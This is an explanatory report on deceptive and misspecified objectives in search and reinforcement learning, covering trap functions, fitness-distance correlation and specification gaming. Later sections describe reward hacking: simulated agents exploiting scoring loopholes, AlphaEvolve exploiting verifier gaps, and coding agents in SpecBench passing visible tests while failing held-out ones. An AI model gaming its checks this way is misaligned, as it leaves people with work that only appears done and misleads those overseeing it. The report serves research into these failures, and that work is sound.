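# Deceptive and Misspecified Objectives: Two Ways Goal-Driven Search Fails

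## What are the two ways an objective can fail a search?

An engineer may not know how to write a controller that makes a two-legged robot walk, but can run any given controller in a simulator and measure how far the robot gets before it falls. Computer scientists have a large family of methods for problems like this. Luke (2013), in *Essentials of Metaheuristics*, describes them as methods for cases where you don't know how to find a good solution but can grade any candidate you see.

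These methods repeatedly propose a candidate, score it, and keep or discard it. Hill climbing, the simplest version, starts with one candidate, makes a small change, and keeps the changed version if it scores higher. It stops when no small change raises the score. Evolutionary computation keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the better scorers. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, fits the same description more loosely. Its candidates are policies (rules for choosing actions), and training shifts the current policy towards whatever earned more reward.

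Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. A large language model proposes new programs by rewriting some of the better ones in the current population. An evaluator, usually code supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program, and the higher scorers become the parents of the next round. The paper introduces the idea with a simpler search, for a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no closed loops of four links. The search starts with a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score, which is the number of links minus a penalty for each forbidden shape.

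The score in such a loop is called the *objective*, or F. It is called a "fitness function" in evolutionary computation and a "reward function" in reinforcement learning. The *optimum* is the candidate with the highest score. A *local optimum* scores higher than every candidate one small step away but is not the best overall, so a hill climber can get stuck there. *Local Search*, a set of university course notes, describes the spread of scores over all the candidates as a "landscape", and much of the field's language (peaks, plateaus, ridges) comes from that picture.

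The *intended outcome*, which lies outside the loop, is what the designers want, whether or not the score captures it. U(x) is the worth of a candidate x by that standard. There is usually no formula for U. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats the true reward and the score under optimisation as separate functions. Wahi calls the true reward an idealisation that researchers can approximate only with imperfect instruments, such as independent tests or expert review. F, by contrast, is whatever number the running code returns, even if the code has bugs.

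### Deceptive and misspecified objectives

An objective is *deceptive* when its optimum is what the designers want but following improvements in the score leads the search elsewhere. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them, while escaping starts with pushing them together, which looks like a step back. The term does not refer to an AI system that lies.

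Lehman and Stanley's definition is broader. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the desired objective in a reasonable amount of time. They note that this departs from Goldberg's technical sense of the word from 1987, which concerned small genetic building blocks that do not combine into the best solution. Their definition also covers scores that give no direction at all. Georgiev and colleagues met a similar problem when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the touching cylinders would have been a correct way to score each arrangement, but it would have given the search little guidance, because a near miss scores no higher than a wide one. A continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. The count is strictly uninformative, not deceptive, but the result is similar,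 since the search still falls short of an optimum worth reaching.

An objective is *misspecified* when its optimum is not the intended outcome. This tends to lead to *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm rewarded for the height of a red block's underside flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They attribute the failure to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did its job. Misspecification is a property of the score, but gaming also depends on the search, because a weak search may never get far enough to exploit a badly written score.

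*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning and summarises the problem as methods often giving you what you asked for but not what you wanted. It sorts the failures into cases where a system games its training signal and cases where it breaks a constraint that the developers thought the environment enforced. This report treats both as misspecified objectives. If a simulator has a bug that lets a robot slide along the ground with its legs hooked together, the score rewards sliding, whether or not the designers meant it to.

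Some researchers define misspecification more strictly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. By this definition, a score that swaps two mediocre candidates is misspecified even if it ranks the right candidate first, though it would not be misspecified under the definition based on the optimum.

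A result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to judge an objective by its optimum rather than by how it orders outputs. Shang and colleagues studied policy gradient, the standard way of training language models by reinforcement learning, in a simplified mathematical setting. In one experiment, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and everything else has −1. Training on the true reward, which passes every test of specification, stalls on the mediocre output when that output starts out much more probable than the best one. They proved that the stall has no upper limit and lasts longer the rarer the best output is at the start. When they gave the mediocre output a wrong reward of −1, training reached the best output without stalling. The altered reward fails the test of order, since it no longer separates mediocre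 from bad, but its optimum is right and training on it works better.

They saw a similar effect in a real model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts that each carried two constraints, and gave half a point for each constraint met. When one constraint was noticeably easier for the model at the start, training could end with the model having learned only that one. In those cases, rewarding the model only when it met both constraints could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work. Both schemes have the same optimum, a response that meets both constraints, so the difference in results comes entirely from the path training takes.

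Defining misspecification by the optimum ignores errors in the rest of the ranking. These errors matter when a search stops halfway, because it then returns a candidate from the middle. The accounting in the next part counts the resulting damage as a failure of search, although someone with a better score available might fairly blame the score.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is a third problem, distinct from deception and misspecification. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the specification has no flaw.

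### Splitting the loss

A little arithmetic separates the two failures. Let x be the result that a search returns, x_F the best candidate by the written score, and x_U the best candidate by real worth. The loss is the worth of x_U less the worth of x, and it splits in two:

U(x_U) − U(x) = [U(x_U) − U(x_F)] + [U(x_F) − U(x)]

The equation holds for any score, any standard of worth and any search, because the two U(x_F) terms cancel. The first bracket is the *specification error*, which is what the designers would lose even if the search found the optimum of their score. The second is the *search error*, which is the further loss from returning something other than that optimum.

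Machine translation has a similar division. In *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a search error occurs when the decoder, the component that picks the output, misses the highest-scoring translation, and a model error occurs when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. These terms classify mistakes, whereas the identity measures the size of each kind in units of worth.

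F affects the identity only by determining x_F, so adding ten points to every score, or doubling them all, changes neither error. The more obvious measure, score minus worth, does not have this property. Wahi also uses that gap, but warns that it shifts with the units of the score and so cannot compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration. In Wahi's simplest case, the score equals the true reward plus a constant. The gap then equals the constant, but the score still ranks every output correctly, so its specification error is zero.

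If several candidates tie for the top score, the split between the two brackets depends on which one we choose as x_F. The identity also takes the set of candidates as given, so if a search's format for controllers can't express one that walks, neither bracket includes that loss.

### A corridor with six positions

In an invented example, a hill climber starts at position 2 in a corridor of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. At each step it moves to the neighbouring position with the higher score, if that score beats the one at its current position. Otherwise it stops. The score and the worth agree everywhere in landscape A, and everywhere except position 5 in landscape B.

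| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape A: score F and worth U | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Landscape B: score F | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Landscape B: worth U | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

On landscape A, the climber starts at position 2, which has a score of 2. Position 3 scores 1 and position 1 scores 3, so it moves to position 1 and then to position 0, which scores 4. It stops there because the only neighbor scores lower. Position 5 has both the highest score and the highest worth, so x_F and x_U coincide. The specification error is 5 − 5 = 0 and the search error is 5 − 4 = 1. The whole loss is search error, and the objective is deceptive. To reach position 5 from position 2, the climber would have to pass through positions 3 and 4, which score 1 and 0. These are *stepping stones*, candidates that matter for what they lead to rather than for their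 own score. A climber that started at position 4 would have reached position 5 in one move.

The loss is small only because the numbers are small. If position 5 held 100, the climber would still take the same two steps to position 0, and the loss would be 96.

On landscape B, every step to the right raises the score. The climber goes from 2 to 3 to 4 to 5 and stops at the score's optimum, which is worth 0. The best position is worth 4. The specification error is 4 − 0 = 4 and the search error is 0 − 0 = 0, so the whole loss is specification error. The objective is misspecified but not deceptive, because a climber reaches its optimum from any starting point.

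The remedy for each landscape does not help on the other. Restarting the climber at random positions fixes A as soon as one restart lands on position 4 or 5, but on B every restart ends at position 5, which is worth 0. Correcting the score at position 5 from 5 to 0 fixes B but does not help on A, where the scores are already correct.

Search error can be negative, but specification error cannot, because x_U is by definition the best there is. If the climber on landscape B is halted after two moves, it is on position 4, worth 4, and the total loss is zero because a specification error of 4 and a search error of −4 cancel out. A low total loss therefore doesn't prove that the objective is sound. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found cases like this in practice in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, where exact search showed that a translation model gave its highest score to an empty translation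 for more than half the sentences in a test set.

A system can suffer from both failures. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does well when it has a smooth score to climb and sometimes struggles otherwise. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited loopholes in the set-up. Some loopholes arose because a verifier tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, when the mathematics required it everywhere, and better hill climbing would not have closed them.

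Lehman and Stanley concluded from their experiments that pursuing an objective may itself cause a search to fail. They proposed novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how well they score. Their argument starts from cases like landscape A. Later arguments for open-ended search often extend the conclusion to cases like landscape B, where the search easily follows the score to something nobody wanted. For any such proposal, it therefore matters which of the two brackets shrinks when the objective is removed.

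## How can a correct objective lead a search away from its goal?

The word "deceptive" comes from work on genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary computation that stores each candidate as a string of bits. A genetic algorithm copies high-scoring strings more often than low-scoring ones, occasionally flips a bit (mutation), and cuts pairs of strings at the same place and swaps the ends (crossover). Researchers write a pattern with stars in the free positions, so 0\*\*\*\* stands for every five-bit string that begins with 0. According to the "building blocks hypothesis", the algorithm finds short patterns whose strings score well on average and then joins them into longer ones.

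Combining good short patterns works if they are fragments of the best string. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, trace the opposite case to a 1980 dissertation by A. D. Bethke, who constructed scores under which the best string belonged to short patterns with poor averages. Combining the patterns with good averages then produces a bad string. David Goldberg later called such scores deceptive, in work that began in 1987.

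### A trap with five bits

Suppose a search runs over strings of five bits, and each string scores 4 minus its number of ones, except that 11111 scores 5. The score also equals the string's worth, so 11111 is the string the designers want and the specification error is zero.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of this kind | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
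| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Distance to 11111 (bits that differ) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sixteen strings that begin with 0 contain two ones on average, so their average score is 2.0. The sixteen that begin with 1 contain three ones on average. Under the general rule their average score would be 1.0, but 11111 scores 5 instead of −1, and those six extra points raise the average to 1.375. If a population holds each string once and picks parents in proportion to score, 59% of the parents will begin with 0. The same holds at every other position, so selection favours zeros everywhere.

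Looking at longer patterns doesn't help until the whole string is in view:

| Positions fixed | Average score if all are 0 | Average score if all are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

A hill climber that always takes the best single flip does no better. It reaches 11111 only if it starts there or at one of the five strings with four ones. From the other 26 strings it climbs to 00000 and stops, because the strings next to the optimum have the lowest score and the climber never moves to them. Mutation can flip all five bits at once, but if it flips each bit with probability 1/5, it turns 00000 into 11111 about once in 3,125 tries, compared with once in 32 for random guessing.

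A single five-bit trap has only 32 strings, so a search can check them all. Traps matter when a problem contains many of them. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) builds larger test problems by joining small deceptive functions end to end. If a 20-bit string contains four copies of the five-bit trap and their scores are added, the hill climber needs a lucky start in all four blocks, which happens about once in 800 starts.

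### What the looser definition leaves out

Lehman and Stanley's looser definition depends only on whether a reasonable algorithm reaches the goal in reasonable time, not on patterns or averages. One reason to want such a definition is that a test based on averages can miss objectives that still mislead a search. If 11111 scores 16 instead of 5, strings beginning with 1 average about 2.06, compared with 2.0 for strings beginning with 0, and the averages for longer patterns also favour ones. The objective is then no longer deceptive by the test of averages, but the hill climber still ends at 00000 from the same 26 starts.

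The looser definition, however, no longer explains why the search fails. Forrest and Mitchell studied a good example, a family of functions from Reiko Tanese's dissertation. Each function adds up 32 terms, and in the versions they examined, each term depends on eight bits. On 32-bit strings, a genetic algorithm never found the optimum in 20 runs, and its best string averaged 88% of the maximum. When they spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, it found the optimum in 19 of 20 runs. The search space was vastly larger, but each bit now belonged to about two terms on average instead of eight, so improving one term damaged fewer others.

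Forrest and Mitchell blamed uninformative short patterns and this overlap rather than deception. Under the looser definition, the 32-bit functions would still count as deceptive, even though their short patterns don't point the wrong way.

A few lines after their definition, Lehman and Stanley also give a narrower description, in which a deceptive objective function misleads by "actively pointing the wrong way". Later papers have used different parts of this account. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, quote the narrower description, while Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, equate deception with problem hardness. The narrower description is more useful for diagnosis because a slow search may need only more time or a better algorithm, whereas more time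 does very little for a climber sitting on 00000.

How hard a deceptive objective makes a search depends on the algorithm and the encoding as well as the score. *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions* (He, Chen and Yao, 2012) compares functions that share the same optima, using a simple algorithm that keeps one candidate, mutates it and retains the better of the two. Deceptive functions were the hardest for this algorithm and functions with a single peak were the easiest. But the paper also shows that the easiest function for one algorithm can be the hardest for another. Forrest and Mitchell point out that deception is, strictly, a property of a particular encoding of a problem. Encoding the same candidates differently could remove it, though finding such an encoding is usually intractable.

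### How much does deception matter?

Lehman and Stanley mention a dispute over whether a problem must contain some deception to be challenging. Whitley (1990), in *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search*, concluded that it must. The reasoning follows from Whitley's definition. As Forrest and Mitchell report it, a problem contains deception if the best pattern over some positions disagrees with the best pattern over a larger set that includes them. If a problem contains none, the better value at each single position agrees with the optimum, so someone who knew the average fitness for each value at each position could find a 32-bit optimum with 32 comparisons.

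*Deception Considered Harmful* (Grefenstette, 1992) argued that the field may have overemphasised deception, as did Melanie Mitchell and colleagues. Forrest and Mitchell pointed out that genetic algorithms easily solve many slightly deceptive problems, yet can struggle on the "Royal Road" functions, which Mitchell and others designed without any deception. Whitley's argument also assumes that the algorithm knows the averages, but a genetic algorithm has to estimate them from its own finite population, which soon fills up with near-copies of a few strings.

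The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about what the averages would show and the other about what a real algorithm learns from them. Forrest and Mitchell seem to have the better case on the practical question of which problems will defeat a search. They also object that many definitions consider only whether the search finds the global optimum, even when the second-best solution is almost as good. Measuring search error in units of worth avoids this problem, since a search that ends at 00000 in the five-bit trap loses only one point.

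### Fitness-distance correlation

Forrest and Jones (1995) proposed a single number for how well a score guides a search. For a set of candidates, it takes the scores F and the distances D to the optimum (or to the nearest one, if there are several), and calculates

FDC = C_FD / (σ_F σ_D)

Here C_FD is the covariance, the average product of the two quantities minus the product of their averages, and σ_F and σ_D are their standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and +1. When the aim is a high score, −1 means the score rises linearly as the distance to the optimum shrinks, which is perfect guidance. A positive value means scores tend to improve with distance from the optimum.

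Over all 32 strings, the trap's average score is 1.6875, the average distance is 2.5 and the average product of the two is 5. The covariance is 5 − 4.21875, or about 0.78. The standard deviations are about 1.18 for the score and 1.12 for the distance, which gives a correlation of about +0.59. Altenberg (1997) explains in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* that Jones treated problems with a correlation of +0.15 or more as misleading and those with −0.15 or less as straightforward. Problems in between need to be checked on a scatter plot.

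Altenberg then built a counterexample whose score depends on how often a string switches between 0 and 1, adjusted so that the score has practically zero correlation with the number of bits that differ from the optimum. That would suggest a hard problem, yet a genetic algorithm using only crossover found the optimum in 41% of its runs on 50-bit strings, and the successful runs had examined about a billionth of the possible strings. When Altenberg measured distance in crossovers instead of differing bits, the correlation predicted the result correctly, so a useful distance has to count steps that the search can take.

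A more basic limit is that a strongly negative correlation is evidence against deception but not against misspecification, because the calculation assumes that the optimum of the written score is the right destination. Landscape B in the corridor example has a correlation of exactly −1, although the position it leads to is worth nothing. Measuring distance from position 4, the one the designers want, still gives about −0.91, because the score is wrong at only one of the six positions.

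In practice the optimum is usually unknown, so researchers substitute the best candidate found so far, as does the pyXla toolbox described in *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026). Suppose a search of the five-bit trap has sampled every string except 11111. The best string in its data is 00000, and each of the 31 scores equals 4 minus the distance to 00000. The correlation between score and distance is therefore −1, which would indicate perfect guidance even though the objective had deceived the search.

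### Sparse, flat and deceptive scores

In reinforcement learning, people often discuss deceptive rewards together with *sparse* ones, which rarely give any signal. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot on its way to a coffee machine. A reward given only on arrival is sparse, because the robot must get many actions right before it learns anything. A reward for reducing the straight-line distance gives constant feedback but is deceptive, because it may lead the robot into a dead end. If the robot drives through a wall to reach the machine, it has gamed the reward.

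In a sparse version of the trap, 11111 scores 5 and every other string scores 0. A strict hill climber again succeeds from only six of the 32 starts. But if it may also move between strings with equal scores, it will wander among the strings that score 0 until it reaches 11111. Allowing equal-score moves doesn't help on the original trap, because every flip away from 00000 lowers the score. Deceptive feedback can therefore be worse than no feedback, as *Go-Explore* (2019) also argues.

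A landscape can have flat regions and still have useful slopes elsewhere. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) studied artificial landscapes with adjustable amounts of flatness, and found that adding flatness made deceptive landscapes easier to search and easy ones harder. This makes sense because flattening removes information, which hurts a search only if that information was useful.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) turned a sparse reward into a deceptive one by adding a small penalty. Their agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sent the agent back, so it had to probe for the path and remember what it learned. When the only reward was 1 for success, agents with five kinds of memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. The researchers then subtracted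 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path. The optimum did not change, since an agent can avoid the penalty, but success fell to zero for all five kinds of memory.

Ignoring discounting, an agent that falls ten times and then reaches the goal earns about 0.92, one that falls ten times without reaching it earns −0.08, and one that stays on squares it knows to be safe earns 0. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so it first learns to stop exploring. Over most of the training, the median number of falls per episode was zero, and episodes ran to the time limit. A penalty caused no such collapse in a different task, where the agent had no comparable way to avoid it by staying put. A small penalty on exploration seems to do the most harm when the agent can avoid it by doing nothing.

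### Remedies that keep the objective

Lehman and Stanley review many methods that counter deception while keeping the objective. One is *niching*, which makes similar candidates compete mainly with one another. Fitness sharing, a form of niching, divides a candidate's score by the number of candidates like it, including itself. Ten copies of 00000 then score 0.4 each, less than a lone 11100, which scores 1. That keeps part of the population closer to 11111. But a lone 11110 still scores 0, so fitness sharing does not reward the last step before 11111.

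*Simulated annealing* sometimes accepts a worse candidate, usually less often as the search goes on. To leave 00000 by single flips, it has to get through four worsening steps before the fifth improves the score, and every step back towards 00000 also improves the score. It can escape a five-bit trap this way, but a longer trap has more worsening steps, which makes escape less likely.

Graded tasks replace the single objective with a series of easier ones. For the trap, a designer could first reward 1s and then switch to the real score. This solves the trap, but only because the designer already knows where the optimum is. Lehman and Stanley raise the same objection for ambitious goals, whose stepping stones may be impossible to identify in advance.

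Adding a second objective can also help. Suppose the second objective is the number of ones, and the search keeps every string that no other string beats on both objectives. Then 00000 (4 and 0) no longer displaces 11110 (0 and 4). The search keeps strings all along the path to 11111, which beats every other string with 5 and 5. Again, the result depends on the choice of second objective. Lehman and Stanley note that splitting a problem into several objectives can make it either easier or harder.

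They object that all these methods only cope with the "underlying pathology", which is that the score still leads the search in the wrong direction. If local optima are everywhere, the search will probably still end up in one. Woolley and Stanley add that the problem starts with rewarding resemblance to the goal, because the stepping stones to it often don't resemble it. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze has this problem whenever the route first leads away from the exit.

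The trap comes from the combination of the objective and the available moves, so changing either can remove it. If the hill climber could also flip all five bits at once, it would reach 11111 from every start with the same scoring function. The difficulty is knowing which move to add.

Lehman and Stanley later worked with Ecoffet and colleagues on Go-Explore, a method that keeps the reward but changes the search. Go-Explore stores an archive of the states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It can keep a stepping stone that has earned no reward so far. It still uses the game's reward to choose which of several routes to a state to keep, and later to train the final policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, it scored 43,791, against 11,618 for the best earlier method. On Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same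 test conditions, it scored 6,954. These runs relied on a simulator that could restore any saved state, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

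## What happens when the objective itself is wrong?

The climber in the five-bit trap failed at its objective because it got stuck on 00000 when a higher score was available. With a misspecified objective, a search can reach the top score and still return something nobody wanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to a student who gets the marks by copying someone else's homework, without learning the material.

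They define specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. A walking robot that falls over and scores nothing has simply failed, because it doesn't satisfy the specification either. A strange solution that achieves the intended outcome isn't gaming under this definition. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program whose 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol surprised Go experts and proved pivotal. They place such successes on the same spectrum as gamed solutions, and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two.

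Krakovna's earlier post *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which introduced a public list of cases, defines the category more narrowly. It calls the category somewhat vague but limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By that test, a robot with a clumsy walk isn't gaming its score. The choice between the two definitions determines how to count most of the coding-agent failures described below.

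### Two sources of exploits

Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into those that use flaws in the score and those that use loose constraints in the environment. They note that the two kinds overlap, and that the usual fix is to change the score for the first and the environment for the second.

They report one of each from the same test bed, small battles in the video game StarCraft II. In the first case, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One kind of enemy regenerates its shields, so the agents repeatedly let these units recover and damaged them again instead of killing them. In the second, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently, so the reward went up.

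The researchers fixed the second exploit by changing what happens at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the fix had been a penalty for leaving the area, they would have classified the exploit under flawed scores. The category depends partly on the fix the researchers chose, so there is good reason not to give it much weight.

Unstated constraints are easy to miss because people who know the field take them for granted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computation. In one, an evolved lens system was twice as good as the designs that an earlier paper had described as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the requirements did not rule out.

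### The block that flipped

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so they also rewarded intermediate steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1.00 for a finished stack. They counted a brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, because they assumed it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. At one point the code measured the height from the wrong place on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

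In the simpler version from Krakovna and colleagues, the score depends only on the height of the red block's bottom face. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping the red block earns the same score as stacking it on the blue one, and flipping is much easier. The search therefore met the objective as it was specified. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, which would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

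The original reward complicates the diagnosis. A finished stack earned four times as much as a grasp, so if the stacking reward was active at the time, the flip was only a local optimum of the whole reward, created by a faulty intermediate term. Under the accounting from the corridor example, the loss would then count as search error. Popov and colleagues list the flip among several failures they met while designing the reward, but they don't specify which terms were active.

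Another failure on their list, from the same task, was a case of deception and involved no faulty measurement. The arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

### The creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the controllers of virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored movement on land by average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

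A rough calculation shows why the search went this way. When a rigid pole of height H topples without sliding, its centre of mass ends up H/2 to one side, which gives an average speed of H/20 over ten seconds. A 2-metre pole scores 0.1 metres per second and a 10-metre pole scores 0.5. Any extra height raises the score without a working controller, so a hill climber can easily improve the score while moving further from walking. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began, which removed the energy of its initial stance.

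In a later experiment on creatures that were supposed to jump, Peter Krcah had to correct the scoring more than once. The first score was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity, and some runs produced a tall tower that didn't move. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as well, which looked like a breakthrough from the scores alone. On screen, they were long poles with heavy heads that kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot up into the air.

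Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than doing the task. That explains why exploits appear so early, even if they aren't the best-scoring candidates. Perhaps a very fast runner would have outscored Sims's falling towers, but the evolutionary runs never got far enough to test this.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal account that doesn't depend on reaching an optimum. They call the written score a *proxy* for the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward:

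J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the total reward a policy earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less.

One example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but earns less true reward (1 versus 2).

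Suppose instead that the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each room cleaned. This pair of true reward and proxy is also hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but lower in true reward (2.5 to 3). The highest proxy score still comes from cleaning all three rooms, which is what the owner wants. A hackable proxy can therefore have a specification error of zero, in which case it can mislead only a search that stops before finding the highest-scoring option.

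So far, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it may also act at random, even the safe proxy fails. Suppose we use the first proxy again and every room is worth 1 in true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

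Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Roughly, this is because a policy's expected reward is the sum, over everything it can do, of how often it does that thing times the reward for doing it. Random policies can shift those frequencies by any amount, however small. If the two rewards differ in how much they value one activity relative to another, some small trade between the activities raises one reward and lowers the other.

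The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also needs a set of policies with some "volume", meaning that it includes all the slight variations on at least one policy. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets have volume. If the set of policies is finite, every true reward has at least one safe proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't just copy the true ranking, as with the robot that cleans rooms or doesn't. The existence of a safe proxy doesn't make it likely that the one a designer has written is safe.

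Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they say their definition is arguably too strict. One badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever reach that pair. The definition also covers behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which a search for high proxy scores is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

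*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackable proxies in a way closer to practical concerns. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic example, average speed is the proxy for a true reward based on commute times. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this test is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The test also better reflects the loss a designer would suffer, because it concerns the policy that a successful search would return.

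### Why more search does not close the gap

A better search algorithm makes sense when the objective is deceptive, but it may give worse results when the objective is misspecified. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended outcome.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured something like this in coding agents, language models that write, run and revise software. Each of their 30 tasks asks for a complete system, from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables,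 grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test requires all three in one query. The specification covers these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

They compared three search strategies. AIDE grows a tree of programs and expands the one with the best visible score. Linear revises a single program repeatedly and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps the version with the best visible score. Visible pass rates came close to the maximum in most settings, but the gaps remained, and no strategy was reliably safer. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. With OpenAI's Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out scores and Autoresearch gave the largest gap.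 With the open-source agent OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap.

The gap grew with program size. The abstract gives the growth as 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The main text gives 27 for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), but the worst gap rose from 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

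Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and with Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The most severe cases persisted and often got worse. The trend was stronger in an earlier version of the study, on code for graphics processors. The visible score in that version was the speed of one isolated routine, and the real test was the speed of a full training run that used it. The difference between the success rates on the two measures widened from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

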